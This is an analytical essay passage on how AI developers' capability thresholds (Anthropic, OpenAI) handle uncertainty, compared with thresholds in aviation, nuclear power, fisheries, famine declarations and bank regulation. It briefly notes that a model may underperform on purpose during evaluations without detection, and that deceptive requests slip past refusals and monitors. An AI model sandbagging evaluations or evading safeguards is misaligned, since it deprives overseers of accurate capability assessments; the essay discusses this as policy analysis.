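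Anthropic acted on this reasoning in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain or make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Opus 4 did clearly better than the company's previous best model on some proxy tests, and that some outside testers found it qualitatively different from anything they had tested. Anthropic hadn't determined whether Opus 4 met the threshold, and noted that determining this takes longer as models get closer to it. It applied the stricter ASL-3 safeguards anyway. They included separate AI models that block dangerous questions and answers, and more than 100 security controls. The safeguards were ready in time because Anthropic had decided after its previous launch to prepare them.

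In the accompanying announcement, *Activating ASL3 protections*, Anthropic said it might remove the safeguards if it later concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold. Nine months later, it still described the evidence on biological risk as ambiguous and had been improving the safeguards.

Anthropic had similar trouble with its threshold for automating the work of an entry-level AI researcher. On 10 February 2026, it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed the threshold, but wrote that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for every new frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Crossing the threshold would have required a similar analysis. Anthropic had in effect replaced a difficult judgement with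 an easier comparison to an earlier model.

Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote the whole policy, and version 3.4 no longer contains the 2025 rule. It recommends that all frontier developers make a "strong argument" that their models won't make catastrophic harm significantly more likely, but Anthropic says it can't commit to following its industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. The threshold for automated research is now met "if we determine that" one of two conditions holds, which puts the burden of proof back on those who think the model has crossed it. (Anthropic nevertheless declared it met in November, based partly on what it expected from future models.)

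Another threshold keeps some of the old caution. It covers AI systems that could "plausibly" carry out sabotage with irreversible effects, so a developer can't avoid it by pointing out that nobody has demonstrated the ability.

### OpenAI's practice

OpenAI's framework has no equivalent rule. If a model scores below the indicative thresholds on the automated tests, the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that the model isn't High or Critical and recommend no further action. OpenAI says that models "forecasted to reach" Critical should be treated with extreme caution, but it doesn't say that doubtful cases count as Critical.

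In practice, OpenAI has often gone further. In June 2025, it strengthened its biological safeguards as its models approached the High threshold, and it cites this as a precedent for its response to Astra. In December, OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) announced that the company was "planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach 'High'" in cybersecurity. Its models' scores on a set of hacking challenges had risen from 27 to 76 per cent in three months.

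OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), from May, describes GPT-5.5 Instant as the first Instant model that the company treated as High in both cybersecurity and biology. In July, OpenAI did the same for all three GPT-5.6 models, including Luna, the fastest and cheapest, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). In September, it treated Astra as High in biology as a precaution, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds that further laboratory studies might change that conclusion.

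All of this is practice. OpenAI could stop doing it without changing a word of its framework.

### How likely is likely enough?

Taken literally, "cannot rule out" is too strict, since nobody can rule anything out completely. A developer needs some probability at which to act, and this should depend on how bad it would be to apply safeguards to a model that doesn't meet the threshold (a false alarm) and how bad it would be to leave them off a model that does (a miss).

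Let p be the probability that the model meets the threshold, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, and waiting has an expected cost of pM. Acting is therefore cheaper when

p > F / (F + M).

Suppose that unnecessary safeguards would cost $1 billion in delays and lost sales, and that failing to notice that a model has crossed the threshold would bring a 10 per cent chance of $200 billion in damage. That failure would cost $20 billion on average, 20 times as much as unnecessary safeguards. The developer should therefore act if the probability that the model has crossed the threshold is above 1/21, or about 4.8 per cent.

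| Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | Act when the probability exceeds |
|---|---|
| The same | 50% |
| 5 times | 16.7% |
| 20 times | 4.8% |
| 100 times | 1.0% |
| 1,000 times | 0.1% |

The cost of a miss should include only the harm that the safeguards would have prevented. If they would prevent half the harm, the cut-off in the example rises to about 9 per cent. Cheap safeguards are worth applying at much lower probabilities. Monitoring that costs $20 million is worth having above about 1 per cent, even if it would prevent only a tenth of the harm.

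The probability at which a developer would act also depends on whose costs it counts. The developer pays for a false alarm, but other people bear most of the cost of a miss. If the developer expected to bear only $2 billion of the $20 billion, and considered only its own losses, it would wait until the probability passed 33 per cent.

The main difficulty is estimating the probability. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) says that confident quantitative statements about the risk of catastrophic harm from AI-assisted weapons weren't yet feasible. Small disagreements about the estimate can also change the decision. In the earlier example about proxy tests in biology, a model that failed a test had about a 4 per cent chance of being Critical if a Critical model would fail 20 per cent of the time, and about an 8 per cent chance if it would fail 50 per cent of the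 time. With a cut-off of 4.8 per cent, the developer should wait in the first case and act in the second. The decision changes at a failure rate of 27 per cent, and the true rate is unknown.

The formula can still help check whether a company's decisions are consistent. If a company thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its model meets a threshold and does nothing, it is treating a miss as at most nine times as bad as a false alarm. Outsiders could ask the company to defend that ratio.

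### What seven failures rule out

A few failed attempts rule out very little. Astra, for example, solved none of the seven "Elite" challenges in Irregular's tests. If its true success rate on such challenges were r, the chance of seven failures in a row would be (1 − r)⁷. The highest rate that the result doesn't exclude at 95 per cent confidence is given by

(1 − r)⁷ = 0.05, so r ≈ 0.35.

The result is therefore compatible with a model that solves up to about 35 per cent of such challenges. For larger tests, the upper limit on the success rate is roughly three divided by the number of attempts, so a hundred failures in a row would still allow a rate of about 3 per cent.

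Attackers can also keep trying. If a model's true success rate were at this upper limit, someone who made as many attempts as the testers did would have a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Testers therefore need many more attempts than an attacker would make. They would need about 5,840 failures in a row to show with 95 per cent confidence that an attacker who tries 100 times has at most a 5 per cent chance of success.

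Like the earlier sample sizes, these figures assume independent attempts and typical targets. The seven Elite challenges may be much harder than the systems an attacker would choose, in which case a model's failure on them is even weaker evidence of safety.

### Counting refusals as successes

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, so a low score on a test of dangerous knowledge may only show that the training worked. In its tests for High biological capability, OpenAI therefore counts refusals as correct answers, which gives an upper bound on what the model knows.

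One of these tests has 60 multiple-choice questions on practical knowledge that people usually pick up by working in a laboratory. Astra answered 38 correctly, or 63.33 per cent, well below the indicative threshold of 80 per cent. It refused or gave incomplete answers to another 16. Counting all 16 as correct raises its score to 90 per cent, and it would have reached the threshold by getting 10 of them right. SecureBio, which ran its own biology tests on Astra, excludes refusals from its scores. That method would give about 86 per cent here, also above the threshold.

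OpenAI's method is suitably cautious, but it becomes less informative as safety training improves. A model that refused every question would score 100 per cent whether or not it knew any biology. OpenAI attributes most of the very large jumps in some of its reported scores to safety training rather than greater capability. Testing a version of the model that doesn't refuse is better, if the company can make one without weakening the model's abilities.

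### When every new model triggers

An easy test can rule out a capability only while models still fail it. In May 2025 Anthropic's tests could still distinguish between its models, since Claude Sonnet 4 didn't come close to the threshold that the company worried the more capable Opus 4 might have reached. OpenAI has since retired two tests for High cyber capability because they are saturated, meaning recent models score too well for the results to be useful. It is considering retiring two of its four tests for High biological capability for the same reason. Once all the easy tests are saturated, every new model triggers the safeguards, including small ones like Luna.

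Anthropic's 2025 policy had a similar shortcut for AI research. The company could rule out both research thresholds by showing that a model was unable to do a wide range of software tasks that take two to eight hours. This saves a lot of work, but once models can do the tasks, the company has to test for the full threshold.

It may not matter much if every model triggers the safeguards, as long as they are affordable. Anthropic found the cost of ASL-3 reasonable, and a company can apply such safeguards to everything it releases. But the trigger then no longer shows which models are more dangerous. It also doesn't persuade others to act. Anthropic had hoped its thresholds would convince other companies and governments to take precautions, but found that its own uncertainty made for "a weak external case". At the Critical level, safeguards cost far more and may include a halt to development,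 so a company is unlikely to accept a trigger that every new model sets off.

Harder tests avoid saturation but bring back the original problem, because nobody knows whether a Critical model would pass them. OpenAI treated uncertain evidence about Astra's biological capability as a reason to act at the High level, but treated failure on four difficult and tentative tests as a reason not to act at the Critical level.

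A model may also underperform on purpose, and OpenAI thinks it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra doing so covertly.

### The company decides what it has ruled out

Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, decided whether the company had shown that a model was "sufficiently" below a threshold. For Opus 4, Anthropic concluded that it had ruled out the need for ASL-4, the next level of safeguards.

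*Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* objects that Anthropic hadn't publicly defined ASL-4, although in 2023 it had promised to do so by the time it reached ASL-3. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a later revision had changed how the levels worked. The objection is partly right, because the 2025 policy described the weapons capability that would call for ASL-4 (substantial help to state programmes with moderate resources) but left the safeguards for a future update. A company can rule out a capability before it has designed the safeguards for it, but it has a strong incentive to conclude that it doesn't need safeguards that don't exist yet.

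The standard for ruling something out can also become weaker. Under the 2025 rule, Anthropic might have had to act as though Claude Mythos 5 had crossed its threshold for novel weapons, because it was unsure whether the model had. Its current policy requires it to publish its view on whether a model has crossed a threshold, but not to treat doubtful cases as crossings.

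## How do aviation, nuclear power and fisheries replace "never" with a probability?

None of the AI policies described so far specifies how unlikely a dangerous capability must be before a company may treat it as absent. Aviation, nuclear power and fisheries have a similar problem. People want crashes, meltdowns and fish stock collapses never to happen, but no finite amount of testing can show that they won't. Authorities in each field therefore chose an acceptable probability and ways to estimate whether an aircraft, a reactor or a fish stock meets it.

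### One in a billion flight hours

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new types of airliner. Its rule on aircraft systems, 14 CFR 25.1309, requires any catastrophic failure condition to be "extremely improbable". A catastrophic failure would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), which contains the current rule, defines an extremely improbable failure as one "not anticipated to occur" in the whole working life of all aeroplanes of a type. Nobody could confirm by observation that a failure meets this definition until every aeroplane of that type had retired.

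The number that makes the rule usable is in separate guidance. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) equates "extremely improbable" with a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour, or less. The figure goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours, and guessed that a tenth of these came from faults in aircraft systems:

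10⁻⁶ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁷ per flight hour.

Adding up every hazard on an aircraft to check it against this total proved impractical. The regulators instead assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions, and gave each an equal share:

10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

All three inputs are round numbers, and the assumption of 100 conditions was made mostly for convenience. But the steps are public, so anyone who thinks aircraft now have 500 such conditions can recalculate the limit. The FAA has kept the limit because aircraft built under it have been acceptably safe.

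*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) calculates that a failure with a probability of one in a billion per flight hour has about a 10 per cent chance of happening at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. That implies about 100 million flight hours, or nine hours a day for each aircraft. If each aircraft had 100 catastrophic failure conditions, all exactly at this limit, the expected number of catastrophes in the same fleet would be about ten. The FAA says its figures aren't goals for the accident rate.

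Besides meeting the probability limit, a design must ensure that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the manufacturer calculates that failure to be. A design that meets the limit still doesn't comply if experience suggests that the catastrophe can happen.

The current rule also limits hidden faults. In one of the FAA's examples, a part has a four-in-a-million chance per hour of failing without anyone noticing. If engineers check it every 1,000 hours, there is up to a 0.4 per cent chance that it has already failed. A second failure, with a probability of one in four million per flight, would then be catastrophic. The probability of both is one in a billion, but the design isn't acceptable, because the rule limits the probability of the hidden fault to 0.1 per cent. Checking the part every 250 hours would reduce that probability to the limit. AI developers' frameworks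 have no equivalent limit on exposure between rounds of tests.

### Why testing can't confirm the figure for software

Engineers know how often valves and relays fail because they have used them for decades. Software fails when an input triggers a mistake that was there from the beginning, not because it wears out. A new program has no operating history from which to estimate how often that will happen.

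Testers could run the program and see how long it goes without failing. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its hourly failure rate is below a given limit, they would need a number of failure-free hours equal to about three divided by that limit. This follows from the same formula that earlier gave 59 successes in a row.

| Failure rate per hour | FAA's term for a failure at this rate | Failure-free hours needed | Time for one copy |
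|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Probable | 3,000 | 4 months |
| 1 in 100,000 | Remote | 300,000 | 34 years |
| 1 in 10 million | Extremely remote | 30 million | 3,400 years |
| 1 in a billion | Extremely improbable | 3 billion | 342,000 years |

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. One copy would run for an average of ten billion hours, or about 1.14 million years, before failing. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait about 114 years on average to see one failure.

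Littlewood and Strigini reached much the same conclusion using Bayesian statistics, in which testers start with a belief and update it as they see evidence. If testers start with no opinion and the software then runs for some period without failing, they should give even odds that it will run for the same period again. They therefore need to see a billion hours without failure before they can give even odds of a billion more. Testers who start out confident need less testing, but they need good evidence for that confidence.

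Engineers often make reliable systems out of less reliable parts by having several do the same job. Suppose three teams write separate versions of a program, a voter takes the majority answer, and each version makes one error per million runs. If the errors are independent, two versions will be wrong together about three times in a trillion runs. At one run a second, that gives a failure rate of about one in 100 million per hour. If the errors aren't independent, the rate could be as high as about one in 100 per hour. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs, in which versions failed together far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. One likely reason is that some inputs are hard for every team. Showing that joint failures are rare enough would take as long as testing the whole system.

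For complex systems that nobody can test exhaustively, the FAA therefore accepts "development assurance", a disciplined process of writing down requirements, checking them, and showing that the design meets them. The process is stricter where a failure would be worse. The aviation software standard that Littlewood and Strigini quote sets no numerical limit on software errors, because no available method could support one with enough confidence. They describe this reliance on process as certifying software by an "insufficient method", since a good process doesn't show that a particular program meets the target.

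British nuclear guidelines instead limited how reliable a plant's designers could assume software was. However good a safety program seemed, they could not assume that it failed less often than once in 10,000 demands. If the plant needed more protection than that, they had to add a separate safety system.

So the one-in-a-billion probability has been measured for some hardware but is closer to an aspiration for software. Strigini has since become blunter, writing in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (2025) that expensive analyses claiming accidents are as improbable as required "are so often wrong".

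### One damaged core in 10,000 reactor-years

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted safety goals for reactors in 1986. *Elevation of the Core Damage Frequency Objective to a Fundamental Commission Safety*, a staff paper (Callan, 1997), states them numerically. The risk that a reactor accident promptly kills an average person living nearby should be at most 0.1 per cent of that person's risk of dying in any other accident. The same percentage applies to deaths from cancer. For example, if one person in 2,000 dies in an accident each year, a reactor may add at most one prompt death per two million people each year.

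Checking these goals directly is hard, because the result depends on how the fuel melts, whether the containment building holds and which way the wind blows. In 1990 the Commission approved a benchmark for an earlier stage of an accident. A reactor should suffer severe core damage no more than about once in 10,000 years of operation. Core damage may harm nobody outside the plant, so this benchmark is stricter than the health goals for some plants, but analysts can estimate how often core damage will occur with fewer assumptions.

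A threshold with a precise number can still be unusable if one of its terms has no workable definition. The Commission also considered a limit of one "large release" of radioactive material per million reactor-years. Its staff gave up trying to define "large" in 1993 because they couldn't find a definition that fitted this frequency without making the limit much stricter than the health goals.

To estimate the frequency of core damage, analysts list the events that could start an accident, such as a broken cooling pipe. An event tree then branches at each safety system that should respond, depending on whether it works. A fault tree works backwards from the failure of each system to the combinations of broken parts, lost power and human error that could cause it. As the NRC explains, analysts add up the frequencies of all the sequences that end in the same outcome.

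Suppose a pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years, the main pump then fails one time in 100, and so does the backup. If the pumps fail independently, this sequence damages the core once in ten million reactor-years:

10⁻³ × 10⁻² × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁷.

If a tenth of the main pump's failures also disable the backup, perhaps because one flood reaches both, the frequency is about ten times higher. At Fukushima in 2011, a tsunami disabled most of the backup generators at once.

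*Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016) describes two complaints that critics made about such estimates after the Fukushima accident. The models gave much lower frequencies than a simple count of the world's major accidents, and they hadn't predicted what happened at Fukushima. The commissioner who started the project behind that report thought the first complaint relied on an oversimplified analysis.

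By then, reactors worldwide had operated for about 14,500 reactor-years, with three major accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. At a rate of one accident per 10,000 reactor-years, we would expect 1.45, and three or more would happen by chance about 18 per cent of the time, so the record is compatible with the benchmark. At one per 100,000, the chance of three or more would be only about one in 2,200. Japanese utilities now report frequencies at or below that lower rate for their reactors.

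The calculation treats all reactors as alike, but Chernobyl's design was unlike any American plant's. It also counts Fukushima as one accident, although three cores melted there. For American plants, the Union of Concerned Scientists notes only one case in four decades in which equipment problems or near misses led to core damage. About 100 reactors running for 40 years would average 0.4 such accidents at the benchmark rate, so one isn't surprising. Operating history can show that an estimate is a hundred times too low, but not whether one plant is twice as dangerous as another. The Commission doesn't base decisions on these estimates alone, which seems right.

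### Fish that nobody can count

The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES) advises governments on fishing in the north-east Atlantic. For many stocks, it sets a lower limit on the total weight of spawning fish, below which the stock may no longer replace itself. Under its precautionary approach, the probability that the stock is below this limit should be no more than 5 per cent.

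Nobody ever observes the true size of a stock. Scientists estimate it from catches, research surveys and the ages of the fish they land. ICES turns the 5 per cent rule into a trigger by setting a second, higher level:

precautionary level = limit × e^(1.645σ),

where σ measures the uncertainty of the estimate and 1.645 is the number of standard deviations that leaves 5 per cent in one tail of a bell curve. With a limit of 100,000 tonnes and a typical σ of 0.2, the precautionary level is about 139,000 tonnes. If scientists then estimate the stock at 130,000 tonnes, it is probably well above the limit. But there is a 9 or 10 per cent chance that it isn't, so the stock fails the test.

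The trigger comes earlier when the data are worse. If σ were 0.4, the precautionary level would rise to about 193,000 tonnes. A fishing industry that wants larger quotas therefore has a reason to pay for better surveys. An AI company whose threshold requires proof has the opposite incentive, since weak tests postpone the trigger.

ICES also applies the 5 per cent figure to long-term plans. Its scientists simulate a stock many times under a proposed fishing rule, with random variation in how many young fish survive, and calculate the share of simulations in which the stock is below the limit in each year.

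The rule depends on σ being accurate. If the model has a consistent bias, the real risk may be far above 5 per cent even when the calculated risk is 5 per cent or less. Canadian scientists overestimated the size of the northern cod stock off Newfoundland for much of the 1980s, and the government closed the fishery in 1992 after the stock had collapsed. Governments can also ignore the advice, and they often set higher quotas than ICES recommends.

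### Attempts to put numbers on AI risk

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung proposed numerical limits for AI in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024). A risk threshold states directly how much risk is too much. For example, it could limit how many percentage points an AI system may add to the chance that cybercriminals cause a given amount of economic damage. They thought risk thresholds were more principled than capability thresholds but harder to evaluate reliably. They therefore advised companies to use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and to base most decisions on the capability thresholds.

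This resembles the American approach to reactors, in which a benchmark for core damage supports a health goal. OpenAI's framework defines severe harm and sets capability thresholds, but gives no probability that connects the two. Without one, outsiders can't work out whether "many" systems should mean five or fifty.

The most useful numbers so far come from *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 forecasters with good track records, about the risk of human-caused epidemics that kill more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk at 0.3 per cent a year. The estimate rose to 1.5 per cent if AI models could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, and fell back to 0.4 per cent if the models also had safeguards and screening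 of DNA orders was compulsory.

A rise of 1.2 percentage points means at least 1,200 extra expected deaths a year. If regulators had capped the increase at one percentage point, the experts' median estimate would have been enough to trigger safeguards once a model passed the test. Most of the experts didn't expect a model to pass until after 2030, but SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, a few months after the survey began. Their forecast of the date was useless as a warning, but their estimate of how much the risk would rise after a model passed could still have supported a trigger. That estimate is an informed opinion, with almost no past cases to check it against.

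SaferAI, a French nonprofit, tried a method closer to reactor analysis. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) contains nine models of cyberattacks, each divided into steps. Human experts, and language models standing in for experts, estimated how a given benchmark score would change the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. The researchers then drew values at random from these estimates many times to get a range of outcomes. They acknowledge significant uncertainty, but argue that published numbers at least let people see where they disagree. Numbers do have that advantage over a word like "many", but every step adds another judgement, and using language models as experts may repeat one mistaken judgement many times.

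Developers have been more cautious about giving probabilities. Anthropic's February 2026 report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 described the overall risk as very low but not negligible. A reader can't tell whether that means one in 100 or one in 100,000.

### What AI lacks

Reactor analysts have failure records. *NRC Reactor Operating Experience Data* (St. Germain, 2014) describes how Idaho National Laboratory collects and checks operating data from American reactors for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's risk studies. AI developers have a few years of incidents, most of them minor, and no shared body collects every near miss. The July intrusion into Hugging Face is one data point, and the developer decided how much to publish about it.

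AI safeguards may also fail together. In OpenAI's tests, about one in twelve deceptive requests for cyber help got past Astra's refusals. If a separate monitor also missed one in twelve, and the two failed independently, only about one request in 140 would get past both. If the same tricks fooled both, the rate would stay at about one in twelve. Independence is a worse assumption for AI than for machinery because attackers look for weaknesses that safeguards share.

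AI systems also change often. The FAA's calculations use failure rates from the stable middle of a part's life, after early defects have appeared and before the part wears out. A manufacturer that modifies a certified aircraft has to reassess the change. AI companies release new models every few months, and users give existing models new tools, so a failure rate measured in March may not apply to the system people use in September.

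Adding a probability also doesn't fix a badly worded condition. ICES can estimate the chance that a fish stock is below its limit because the limit is a definite weight. A developer might promise to act once there is a 5 per cent chance that its model could break into all software. It might then never act, because a single program without an exploitable flaw would keep that chance close to zero.

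The fisheries rule still seems the best fit for AI, provided the condition is clear, because it uses the probability that something is true now rather than the frequency of a disaster that has never happened. A company could act once it saw more than a 5 per cent chance that its model could break into ten of twenty named products. That threshold is close to the 4.8 per cent cut-off in the earlier example of acting under uncertainty. To calibrate σ, the company could record its estimate for every model and later compare it with what the model could do when tested with better tools and more attempts. After a dozen models, outsiders would have some idea how far to trust the estimates.

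Regulators can set safety requirements without a probability when no estimate would be defensible. The FAA exempts some emergency evacuation equipment from its probability rule because too many factors affect whether and how people have to leave an aircraft. It requires particular design features or reliability tests instead. An AI regulator could require isolated test environments and constant monitoring for every model above a certain size, without asking anyone to estimate the chance of an escape. It could also copy the British limit on nuclear software by barring developers from claiming that a single safeguard stops more than, say, 99 per cent of attacks. A company that needed better protection would then have to build a second safeguard and show that the same attack doesn't defeat both.

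## Why do famine declarations, bank capital rules and warming limits confirm a crossing late?

Putting numbers on a threshold doesn't ensure that it triggers in time. The official thresholds for famine, failing banks in the United States and global warming have exact numbers, but they all tend to confirm a crossing late. A famine declaration requires several conditions to hold at once, including that many people are already dying. American bank rules also use harm as evidence, because they depend on losses that a bank has already reported. Scientists usually measure global warming with a 20-year average, which lags years behind the current level.

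### Famine: three thresholds, one of them deaths

UN agencies, governments and aid organisations rank hunger on a five-phase scale called the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC). Under the definition in IPC (2025), a report on Sudan, an area is in famine (Phase 5) when

- at least 20 per cent of households face an extreme lack of food,
- at least 30 per cent of children are acutely malnourished, judged by weight for height, and
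- at least two people in every 10,000, or four in every 10,000 children under five, die each day from causes other than injury.

The rule for declaring famine is a universal condition, but it covers only three indicators, so analysts can check them all. However, an area isn't officially in famine until the slowest indicator crosses its threshold, so the declaration comes late. The slowest is usually the death rate, because people first run out of food, then waste away, and then die.

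Researchers also measure death rates by asking households who has died in recent months. If a survey covers 90 days and finds a rate exactly at the threshold, 1.8 per cent of the population has already died. In a district of 500,000 people, that is 9,000 deaths, though some of them would have happened in a normal year too.

In Somalia, the UN declared a famine on 20 July 2011. Checchi and Robinson (2013), in *Mortality among populations of southern and central Somalia*, later estimated that the crisis killed 258,000 people (range 244,000 to 273,000) between October 2010 and April 2012, according to ENN's *Mortality in Somalia during food insecurity and famine (2010-2012)*. Just over half were children under five. Deaths had begun to rise in late 2010, well before relief efforts got going.

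Aid agencies often say that about half of the victims died before the declaration on 20 July 2011, and the monthly figures make this plausible. UN News' *Somalia famine killed nearly 260,000 people, half of them children* (2013) reports about 30,000 extra deaths a month from May to August 2011. If that rate was steady, about 78,000 people, or 30 per cent of the total, died between 1 May and the declaration. The share reaches half if another 51,000 died between October 2010 and April 2011, or about 7,300 a month.

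Donors had plenty of warning. Two monitoring groups issued 16 increasingly dire warnings as the drought developed, according to ReliefWeb's *Study suggests 258,000 Somalis died due to severe food insecurity*. The first came in August 2010, eleven months before the declaration. In March 2011 several agencies warned that famine was likely if the next rains failed. Philippe Lazzarini, a UN official, later said that the warnings "did not trigger sufficient early action" and that aid workers had great difficulty reaching the worst-hit areas. The strict definition was therefore only part of the problem. Donors could have acted before it was met, but much of the money came only after the declaration.

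### Accepting two thresholds out of three

The IPC accepts weaker proof of famine where data are scarce, though its definition of famine stays the same. Famine with "solid evidence" requires compelling evidence on all three thresholds. Famine with "reasonable evidence" requires clear evidence on two, plus a judgement that the area has probably crossed the third.

If researchers have an independent 80 per cent chance of getting good data on each of three indicators, they will get all three 51 per cent of the time and at least two 90 per cent of the time. The real gain from requiring only two is probably smaller, because a siege that keeps out nutrition surveyors also keeps out people counting deaths.

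In August 2025, the IPC Famine Review Committee (2025), a group of experts who check possible famine findings, applied the weaker standard, "reasonable evidence", to Gaza. The analysts couldn't reach a conclusion about deaths in Gaza Governorate, so the committee examined the evidence itself and found famine there under that standard.

| Governorate | Households in Phase 5 | Child malnutrition | Finding for July to mid-August |
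|---|---|---|---|
| North Gaza | 40% | Too little evidence | Not classified |
| Gaza | 30% | Phase 5 | Famine |
| Deir al-Balah | 25% | Phase 3 | Emergency (Phase 4), with famine projected |
| Khan Younis | 20% | Phase 3 | Emergency (Phase 4), with famine projected |

All four governorates had reached the 20 per cent threshold for food, but only one was officially in famine. North Gaza may have been the worst affected. The committee thought conditions there were similar to those in Gaza Governorate or worse, but it recommended no classification because it knew too little about the people there.

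The declaration came on 22 August, 24 days after an IPC alert. According to a World Peace Foundation table (2024), earlier reviews had found a risk of famine across Gaza in December 2023, projected imminent famine in the north in March 2024, and found a risk across Gaza again in June 2024.

By December 2025, no part of Gaza was in famine, according to UN News' *Gaza famine pushed back, but millions still face hunger and malnutrition* (2025). IPC's *Humanitarian assistance drives food security and nutrition gains* (2026) reports that the number of children in treatment for malnutrition fell from nearly 17,000 in August 2025 to about 2,900 in March 2026. The IPC attributes the improvement to the October 2025 ceasefire and the aid that followed. The declaration may have added to the pressure for both, but nobody can tell how much.

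### Warning of famine before it happens

The IPC can also say that an area is at "risk of famine", meaning that it has a reasonable probability of entering famine if events take a plausible turn for the worse. This condition is probabilistic but doesn't specify a numerical probability. Analysts don't need to show that anyone has died, so the condition can trigger much earlier than a famine declaration.

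Some of these warnings don't come true. In December 2025 the IPC said that all of Gaza was at risk through mid-April 2026 in a worst case of renewed fighting and a halt to supplies (Al-Monitor, *Gaza no longer has famine says global hunger monitor*, 2025). Famine did not return. In November 2026 the IPC eased a similar warning for displaced people in Baidoa, Somalia, because the extreme flooding it had feared had not occurred (Williams, *Baidoa famine risk eases*, 2026). Neither case shows that the warning was wrong, since an event with a 20 per cent probability should fail to occur about four times out of five. But unless the IPC states a probability, outsiders can't check whether it warns too often.

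The warnings can also miss places. On 3 November 2025 the IPC found famine with reasonable evidence in two Sudanese towns, El Fasher and Kadugli, and a risk of famine in 20 other areas. Um Baru and Kernoi, two localities in North Darfur, were not among them. In December, surveys found acute malnutrition in 52.9 per cent of children in Um Baru and 34 per cent in Kernoi, both above the famine threshold for acute malnutrition. The IPC published these figures in an alert, *Famine threshold for acute malnutrition surpassed in two more North Darfur localities* (2026), but its rules don't allow an alert to classify a famine. The Sudan Tribune (2026) reported a later list of 14 areas at risk, which includes both localities.

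The same thing happened in October 2026. allAfrica's *Drought and War Push Darfur and Kordofan Towards Famine* (2026) reports that surveys of two camps in South Darfur found malnutrition rates of 38 and 30.8 per cent, severe hunger and high death rates. The committee called the situation a catastrophe "of historic proportions" but said it had too little survey data for a full analysis. More than six weeks later, two UN agencies still described parts of Sudan as at risk of famine, according to allAfrica's *El Niño Adds New Hunger Hotspots As Conflict Continues to Drive Risk* (2026).

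Missing data can make a crisis look smaller. In September 2025 the IPC counted 375,000 people in Sudan in Phase 5, but it projected only 146,000 for February to May 2026. The IPC said this apparent fall was mainly because it could not classify several of the worst areas, where about 841,000 people live.

A rule like "reasonable evidence" would suit OpenAI's first route to Critical, which also combines several requirements. The company would have to declare the threshold met when tests clearly showed most of the requirements and the rest were likely, much as it chose to do for Astra. Such a rule helps when one piece of evidence is missing but, as Sudan shows, not when investigators can hardly test at all.

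### Banks that fail with enough capital

A bank's capital is what it owns minus what it owes. It absorbs losses before they reach depositors or the government fund that insures them. Since 1991, US law has required regulators to intervene as a bank's capital falls, to limit losses to the fund. This system is called prompt corrective action.

Regulators put each bank into one of five categories, from "well capitalized" to "critically undercapitalized", by the ratio of its capital to its assets. An undercapitalised bank must produce a plan to restore its capital and faces limits on its growth. If a bank's tangible equity falls to 2 per cent of its assets, regulators generally have 90 days to close it or show that another course would be better. In theory, they close the bank while it still has some capital, so the deposit insurance fund loses little.

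After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress ordered its audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), to review prompt corrective action. Among other things, the review examined whether other financial indicators could help regulators deal with trouble sooner, according to CLMR's *Government Accountability Office Reports On Prompt Corrective Action Framework*. The GAO reported in 2011 that every bank that had gone through prompt corrective action for low capital since 2008 and then failed had cost the insurance fund money. These losses were about as large, relative to the banks' assets, as those from failed banks that had not gone through the process.

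Bank capital rules confirm a crossing late because reported capital is a lagging indicator. Suppose a bank has $100 million in loans and owes its depositors $94 million, so its capital is 6 per cent of its assets. If borrowers get into trouble and the loans fall to $92 million in value, the bank can't repay everyone. But it still reports 6 per cent until it recognises the loss, and its managers have good reason to hope that the borrowers recover. Even closing a bank when its reported capital falls to 2 per cent may be too late. If buyers pay 10 per cent less for its assets than the accounts state, someone has to cover a gap of about 8 per cent of their stated value.

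GAO found that earnings, the quality of a bank's assets and a heavy concentration of loans in one sector also helped predict failure. It recommended that regulators consider additional triggers that would require them to act on unsafe practices before a bank's capital fell.

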